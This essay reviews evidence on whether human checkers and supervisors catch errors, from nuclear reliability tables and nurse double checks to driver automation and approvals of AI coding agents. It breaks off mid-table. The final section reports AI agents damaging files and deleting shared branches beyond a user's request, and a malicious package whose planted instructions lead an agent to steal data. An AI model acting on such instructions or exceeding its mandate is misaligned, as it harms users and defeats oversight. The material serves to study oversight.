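If six checks failed independently, each would have to catch only 32% of errors for the set to catch 90%, because $1-0.68^6$ is about 0.90. Checks are more likely to fail nearly independently when they examine different things. For example, an X-ray of the patient on the treatment table can show that the beam is aimed at the wrong place even if everyone who read the treatment plan found nothing wrong with it.

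But the 90% describes what the checks could have caught if staff had carried out each one properly and recognised the error, which pilots in the NASA study often failed to do. The incidents were also near misses, so somebody had already noticed them. Errors that nobody noticed are missing from the data, and they are probably harder to detect than the ones Ford and colleagues studied.

### Putting a number on a checker

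Most organisations have neither an observer in the room nor good records of near misses. Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to include human error in calculations of accident risk. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes the draft version of THERP, the method that sorts dependence into five levels. An analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results.

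The final edition of 1983, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, gives these probabilities that a checker will miss somebody else's error:

| Kind of check | Probability of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine, without written materials | 0.2 |
| Routine, with written materials | 0.1 |
| One-off, with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
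| Requires active participation, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| By a second checker, on a routine task | 0.5 |

An analyst may not count more than two checkers, however many people sign the form.

The draft also gives error rates for inspections on foot, such as a pilot's walk-round. An inspector who ticks off each item while looking at it misses 1% of faulty items, while one who looks at several items and then ticks them all misses 10%. Swain and Guttmann assumed that inspectors would misuse the checklist in this way half the time, which gives an average of 5.5%. Some reviewers of the draft thought even that was too optimistic.

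These numbers are less scientific than they look, because only some of them came from measurements. The handbook's figure for simple arithmetic draws partly on a study in which experienced inspectors made nine errors in 698 calculations. But Swain and Guttmann wrote that they had no objective data for the table on misuse of procedures and had relied on their own experience.

Bell and Swain (1983) acknowledged in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion guide to the handbook's final edition, that records of human error were scarce. Most of the handbook's estimates were extrapolated from similar tasks in other workplaces, and its uncertainty ranges were also a matter of judgement. Unless stated otherwise, the values assume experienced staff in normal conditions with no unusual stress.

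In the cockpit observations, crews failed to catch 48% of wrongly set systems, which suggests that a miss rate of 0.1 may be too low for some routine checks. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those settings may have mattered too little for anyone to mention. The handbook's values are probably most useful for comparing arrangements, for example to see that an active measurement should catch more errors than a glance. They are a poor basis for promising that a particular check will catch 90% of errors.

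### How dependence multiplies failures

THERP also has formulas for what happens when one check follows another. Let $N$ be the probability that the second check would fail if it had nothing to do with the first. If the first check has already failed, the probability that the second fails too is

$$P = a + (1-a)N,$$

where $a$ is the degree of dependence. THERP sets $a$ at 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The formulas usually appear in the form below. The last two columns assume that each check would miss 10% of errors on its own, and that each depends only on the one immediately before it.

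| Dependence | Formula | Second check fails after first has failed | Errors that pass three checks, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 10% | 1 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 14.5% | about 2 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | about 23% | about 5 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 55% | about 30 |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 100 |

If the three checks are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all of them ($0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$). With high dependence, about 30 in 1,000 do ($0.1 \times 0.55 \times 0.55$). A manager who multiplied the three failure rates would therefore underestimate the errors that get through by a factor of about 30.

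High dependence also means that a better second checker helps very little. Suppose two checkers would each miss 10% of errors, and an organisation replaces the second with someone who would miss only 1%. If the checks are independent, the errors that pass both fall from 10 in 1,000 to 1. With high dependence, they fall only from 55 to 50.5, because half of the first checker's misses get through however skilled the second checker is. The organisation would do much better to spend the money on making the two checks less alike.

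Yang and Park point out that the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park have begun to test them with students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. They looked at pairs of steps in a start-up procedure and counted how often a student who failed one also failed the other. Their preliminary estimates of $a$ for eight pairs range from about 20% to 100%, so a single level of dependence would not fit all eight pairs.

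Those estimates don't deserve much weight yet. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two double failures. Yang and Park also had to assume that a student would fail the second step only once in 1,000 attempts if the first had no influence. In one pair of steps, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. But if one student in five would have failed the second step anyway, the same data would show no dependence. The experiment also had one person do both steps, so it doesn't measure how strongly two people's failures are correlated.

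### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have the most experience with second checkers. Many require two nurses to check a dangerous drug, or any drug for a child, before one of them gives it. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the second nurse already knows that answer, perhaps because the first nurse held out the syringe and said what it contains.

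Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and judged three to be good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses double-checked as required. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the rest may have tested either.

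Johanna Westbrook and colleagues did make the distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records to identify errors.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for 1%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. An audit of signatures would have shown excellent compliance despite how few checks were independent.

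Where double-checking was compulsory, the odds of an error were 11% lower with it than without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase. Primed checks may therefore reduce errors, but there was no clear evidence that they did. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

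When the double check was optional and nurses chose to do one, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that the second nurse caused it. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had time to be careful, which would overstate the benefit, or when they were worried about a dose, which would understate it. A nurse who wants help may also get a more serious check than one who needs a signature, which would be a good reason to require fewer checks.

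The observers saw only 36 independent checks among the compulsory ones, too few to settle whether independent checks work. The study does show that they are hard to get. A nurse who asks a busy colleague for a check will naturally explain what needs checking, which tells the colleague what answer to expect.

A simulation offers more encouraging evidence. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, randomly assigned nurses to single or double checks and planted two errors. Double checks caught a wrong dose for the patient's weight more often than single checks did (33% versus 9%), and also a wrong vial (100% versus 54%). Two-thirds of the double checks still missed the wrong dose. The trial was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could be chance.

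### Two people and one instrument

Two people can make the same error without talking to each other if both trust the same machine. In *Automation bias and errors*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave students, working alone or in crews of two, a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The crews were just as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the aid had failed to report, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

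Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional pilots in 2001, and crews again did no better than pilots working alone. In the student experiment, training about this kind of error reduced the number who followed bad advice but not the number who missed unreported problems. Training made no difference among the pilots.

If the two members of a crew had failed independently, the crew should have done considerably better than a person working alone. For example, if one person misses half of the problems that the aid doesn't report, two independent people would both miss only a quarter. Since crews did no better than people working alone, either crew members tended to miss the same problems or each of them checked less carefully than a person would alone.

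A 2018 experiment by Dietlind Cymek gives some support to the second explanation. People who shared the job of monitoring an automated system with a partner checked it less than people who did the job alone. This can cancel the benefit of a second person entirely. If a technician misses 10% of errors and a colleague catches half of those, only 5% should get through. But if the technician starts to miss 20% because somebody else will look later, the pair will miss 10%, the same as the technician did alone.

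### Making the second check different

The design of tasks partly determines how dependent they are. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, when they concern related parts of a system, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. When in doubt, analysts should assume the higher level. Swain and Guttmann consider complete independence between human actions unusual, and warn analysts to be suspicious whenever one person's check of another's work seems to make failure extremely unlikely.

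They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A man who adds up a column and then adds it again in the same direction is likely to repeat his mistake, so dependence is high. If he starts from the bottom the second time, dependence is low. If he and a tax firm each prepare the return separately, their arithmetic errors are independent. But the firm relies completely on his records, so if he wrote down the wrong expenses, both returns will be wrong.

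Two people can work independently and still share an error in the information they start from. Two nurses who separately calculate a child's dose will both get it wrong if the weight in the child's record is wrong. At Bilbao, the captain and the ground staff probably both thought the doors were latched because they sat flush. To catch such errors, the second checker needs to get different evidence, for example by weighing the child again or crouching to look at the latches. The same applies when a person and a program both review an AI agent's action using the agent's own description of it.

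Choosing a second checker involves a compromise. Colleagues with the same training and rank are likely to share assumptions, but judging by the cockpit figures, a junior colleague may not challenge a senior one. Asking a question is also not enough if the senior person's answer settles it, as happened with the vincristine in Nottingham. The second checker has to be able to stop the job until the disagreement is resolved, preferably by looking at something neither person has relied on yet, such as the original prescription.

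## Do people supervising automation catch its mistakes?

People who supervise automation catch some of its mistakes, but they can miss many that they would notice if they were doing the work themselves. The automation may still improve the overall result, because it can prevent more errors than its supervisors miss. How well people and automation work together depends heavily on what the person has to do.

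### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers often automate a factory or power station because they consider its operators unreliable. The designers then leave the same operators whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching for the automation to fail and taking over when it does.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators adjust a process by hand, they make few changes and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may therefore perform like a beginner. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

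Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act within seconds has no time to do this.

Watching for failures is hard because attention fades when almost nothing happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even an attentive operator can't reliably judge which of its decisions are wrong.

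Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. If a failure would develop too quickly for a person to respond, the response has to be automatic. She argued that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Her last irony was that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because operators so rarely get to practise intervening.

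Bainbridge reasoned mainly from examples and small studies, but there is now some direct evidence that skills fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics adopted AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Once AI was in routine use, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

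### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They traced both automation bias and *complacency* (checking an automated system too little) to how people divide their attention.

People with several tasks give the most attention to whichever seems to need it most. Reliable automation seems to need very little, so they check it less the longer it runs without a problem, and when it fails they are busy with something else. Dividing attention this way is reasonable most of the time, since every check takes attention away from another task.

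In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, volunteers missed more of an automated system's failures when they had other tasks to do. They steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures.

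Automation bias can also affect people who look at the relevant information. In some experiments, volunteers followed wrong advice after opening readings that contradicted it. In a 1998 simulator study, pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and about two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. So requiring people to open the right screen before they approve something doesn't guarantee that they will take in what it shows.

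Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. People who have used a reliable system for years have mostly seen it work, so they have more reason to stop checking. Telling them to verify everything doesn't free up the attention to do it. People checked more after training in which they saw the automation fail, but some still accepted wrong advice.

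But a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki point out that an operator who divides attention sensibly will still miss some rare failures. To call an operator complacent, an investigator has to say how often the operator should have checked.

### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their simulated aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

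The experimenters told the students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events over about 67 minutes, the aid gave no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aid's wrong instructions caused even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) likewise found that wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice.

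The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also knew that it made mistakes and where to find the correct information.

Even so, they did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 without it. The aid prevented about 11 errors per student on the 88 events for which it was right, and led to about six on the other 12. It was therefore worth having unless the errors it led to were nearly twice as harmful as those it prevented, as they could easily be if they involved, say, an engine fire.

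The students had little at stake, but the aid failed every five or six minutes. Someone supervising a system that fails once a year might do worse, because people often miss rare targets.

### Radiologists who saw the wrong answer

Trained professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

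| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well with good advice, so testing them only on a working system would have made them look equally competent. With bad advice, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

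These figures probably overstate the harm the suggestions did. All the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without one. A grade can also be slightly off without changing what happens to the patient.

In another mammography study, by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, the AI sometimes failed to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers found was 32 percentage points lower in these cases. Readers also looked at fewer places, which suggests that the missing marks affected how they searched as well as what they concluded.

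Experience sometimes gives more protection against automation's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which AI marked bulges in the brain's arteries where there were none. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as completely normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The study had only nine readers, so a few unusually careful experts could explain this. An expert may also find it easier to dismiss a mark that is visibly wrong than to find a cancer that the AI has not marked.

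### Doctors with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors would recognise bad advice from a chatbot. The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

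In NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the whole gap came from the three cases with altered recommendations, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

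Some of this gap may come from a lack of good advice rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had correct recommendations in the three cases where the other group had errors, so a doctor who recognised and ignored every error might still have scored lower than one who was shown the correct answer. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated this effect from the harm of bad advice.

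Seeing how an AI reached its answer may not help doctors spot its errors, since a wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors a language model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the estimates are so imprecise that a moderate benefit remains possible. A presentation for NASA's online engineering academy makes a case for transparency in automation generally. It argues that the more of a job automation does, the greater the benefit when it works and the worse the problems when it fails, and that transparency can reduce those problems.

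A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training used recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true difference could be anywhere from about one point to 14. The traffic light was also automated, so these doctors may have scored higher only because they trusted it and it happened to be right.

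Evidence from cardiology is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The researchers say the cardiologists usually identified them, and that doctors with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the doctors' own reports, so it probably excludes fabrications that nobody noticed. Still, the study suggests that specialists can catch many of a model's mistakes when they check its claims against the patient's records.

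### When AI sorts the work

The most convincing evidence in favour of AI assistance is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women. Half of the women had Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI first estimated the risk of cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that this estimate determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

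Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If the standard is two readings per woman, only about one in nine women screened with AI had a second reading.

AI-supported screening could find more cancers and still miss others, so Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Sánchez reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Some of these tumours would have grown after the screening, but the count also includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

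ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction, which claims too much. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to find out whether AI-supported screening was unacceptably worse than the standard, and it showed that it wasn't. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was also higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

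In MASAI, a radiologist still examined every woman's images and decided whether to recall her, rather than approving a finished diagnosis. If the AI gave a low risk score to a woman with cancer, one radiologist read her images instead of two. The trial saved time by dropping second readings where they were least likely to matter, which let radiologists spend more of their time on women at higher risk.

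Sorting also makes cancer more common among the mammograms that two radiologists read. Radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, so this may be part of the benefit. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that higher prevalence can also shift radiologists' threshold for calling something suspicious without their realising it. They might similarly relax when they know the AI has put a woman in the low-risk group.

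The MASAI result is compatible with the experiments by Dratsch and Chen, which measured what happens when the AI is wrong. MASAI measured outcomes for everyone in the trial, including the cases where the AI was right. If the AI is right often enough and its errors are not too harmful, patients can benefit even if radiologists catch few of its mistakes. So MASAI doesn't prove that radiologists are good at catching them.

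### Are people and AI better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tried to answer this in 2024 by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

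A little algebra shows why. Suppose that an AI answers correctly with probability $p$. A reviewer corrects a share $x$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $r$ of its right ones. The combination is right with probability

$$p(1-r) + (1-p)x,$$

so the reviewer improves on the AI only if

$$\frac{x}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to avoid adding more errors than they remove. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they have to be at least 19 times as likely. The same reviewer can therefore go from helpful to harmful simply because the AI has improved. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a reviewer who spoils many trivial answers may still be worth having if the errors they stop would be catastrophic.

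In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, to help with diagnosis. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently did not just copy its answers, so they avoided one kind of automation bias but lost most of the benefit of the model's accuracy.

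Later studies have found better results when people and AI work together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance in a later trial on patient care, which gave them information in stages. It adds that the benefits may be larger when doctors have been trained in AI or the AI is part of a structured collaboration. The average in Vaccaro's analysis and the trial by Goh and colleagues both predate current models, so neither should settle how people and AI perform together today.

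### A test driver who was not watching

Drivers who supervise a car's automation may have only a few seconds to catch a mistake, while a radiologist can usually take another minute over an image.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in 2019.

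The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid false alarms, so the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

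The employee was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

It gave her distraction as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it cut the crew to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people, monitored their attention as they drove and left the factory-fitted emergency braking on.

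### Tesla's reminders

Tesla has been revising a similar safeguard for a decade in cars driven by ordinary customers. Its Autopilot system steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but drivers must supervise it at all times. Early versions checked drivers' attention only by detecting slight force on the steering wheel.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla soon began locking drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they repeatedly ignored its warnings. In 2021 it also began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road.

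The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that year because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It updated their software to make the warnings more prominent, add checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

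NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and judging 467 of them relevant. In 211 of these, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver should have been able to avoid or at least hit less hard. For 109 crashes, the agency could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for such a permissive system.

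When NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had identified 20 crashes of cars with the new software. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse some of it. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, because there might have been more without it. As of late 2025, NHTSA had not published a conclusion.

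All of these measures depended on people complying with them. A driver could satisfy the wheel sensor without looking up, much as someone can answer a permission prompt without reading it.

### Drivers learn what the car wants

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied how people respond to such reminders. In the study, published in 2024, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with the system on and received nearly 4,000 reminders to pay attention. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

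Drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated. After the first week, the rate of escalated warnings fell by about two-thirds. But drivers were also looking away more and doing more unrelated things around the time of the reminders. They could stop the warnings without paying attention, so the drop doesn't show that they had become more attentive.

An earlier IIHS study followed 20 drivers, some of whom used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers and controls speed. After a month, the drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start.

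Even drivers who are watching the road sometimes fail to step in when automation makes a mistake. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested 76 drivers on a track in 2018. The automation drove without fault for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers looking ahead with their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Nevertheless, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it and realised too late that it wouldn't.

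A camera can measure where drivers are looking, but not whether they are ready to intervene. The other 55 drivers (72%) didn't crash in this way, so supervision was useful. But that catch rate would be very poor if it applied to every obstacle the automation failed to avoid.

### Two unknowns in one crash rate

Most crashes of a supervised car involve two failures. The automation does something dangerous, and the driver does not correct it in time. If $e$ is the number of dangerous errors the automation makes per million miles and $m$ is the share of them that drivers fail to correct, the number of crashes per million miles is

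$$C = em.$$

Suppose a car makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million miles and its driver misses one in 1,000, resulting in one crash. If engineers cut the errors to 100 but the driver, who now rarely has to intervene, starts to miss one in 100, there will still be one crash per million miles. The crash rate alone wouldn't show that the software had become ten times safer while the driver had become ten times more likely to miss an error.

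NHTSA's findings are good evidence about attention in the crashes it examined. If a hazard was visible for five seconds and the driver did not brake, the driver was probably not watching or was counting on the car to stop. But drivers who braked in time do not appear in the crash files, so the findings don't show how often supervision succeeds.

Crash files are also a poor guide to how safe the automation is. The 211 collisions show that Autopilot sometimes failed to stop for obstacles in its path, but not how many miles it drove per failure, or how many obstacles drivers would have hit without it. People tend to use such systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so comparing their crash rate with the rate for all driving makes the automation look safer than it is. When IIHS looked at insurance claims and crash records in 2024, it found little evidence that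 partly automated driving prevented crashes.

The Uber crash is more informative about the automation because investigators had a detailed log of what the software did. The software had serious faults that would have mattered however attentive the operator was. If she had braked in time, Uber might have recorded a routine intervention, and the faults would have remained until somebody examined the log or another operator looked away.

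Cars without a supervising driver make it easier to separate the software's performance from the supervisor's. In 2025, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo studied 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own estimate, and it applies only to its vehicles and the places where they drove. But attentive supervision can't explain the low crash rate, because no driver was there to correct the software.

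## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions stop the dangerous ones?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands, even though an AI agent that asks for permission stops and waits. Its user has time to read the request, look something up or ask a colleague, while a driver supervising a car may have only seconds to correct a mistake.

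### What the user has to judge

A permission prompt in a programming agent shows the command the agent wants to run. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about such commands again. To answer well, the user has to work out what the command will do and whether it goes beyond what they asked for, and the prompt may not make either clear.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to approve running `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the code in the script. The programmer Simon Willison described a similar risk on his weblog in August 2026. A malicious software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. Willison doubted that any automated check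 could stop this, and a person reading the prompt would see the same ordinary-looking command.

Even a clear command can be hard to judge when the request was vague. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Someone who understood the delete command could still have approved it, because it looked like what they had asked for.

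Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a good approver would have to judge each step as an expert, remember what the agent has already done, follow its plan and foresee side effects. They say current interfaces don't support this much mental work. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

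The number of prompts makes this harder. According to Anthropic, developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. If a careful decision took 30 seconds, 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Some people have approved the action that did the damage. In the study of 290 reports, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, roughly one in nine of the 290, the user approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effect clear. A few reports involved both.

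AI agent incidents documented as well as the Heathrow accident are hard to find. Investigators don't examine incidents such as an agent deleting a folder, so there is seldom a public record of what the approval prompt showed or how long the user looked at it.

### How people answer the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

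Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic had also introduced auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, and people who switched to it no longer answered most prompts. Like any approval rate, neither figure measures what share of bad actions users caught.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which lets an agent do almost anything. In all, 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command.

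*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Sixteen volunteers can't represent all users, but their answers are consistent with the settings that Anthropic found.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

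Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

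| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
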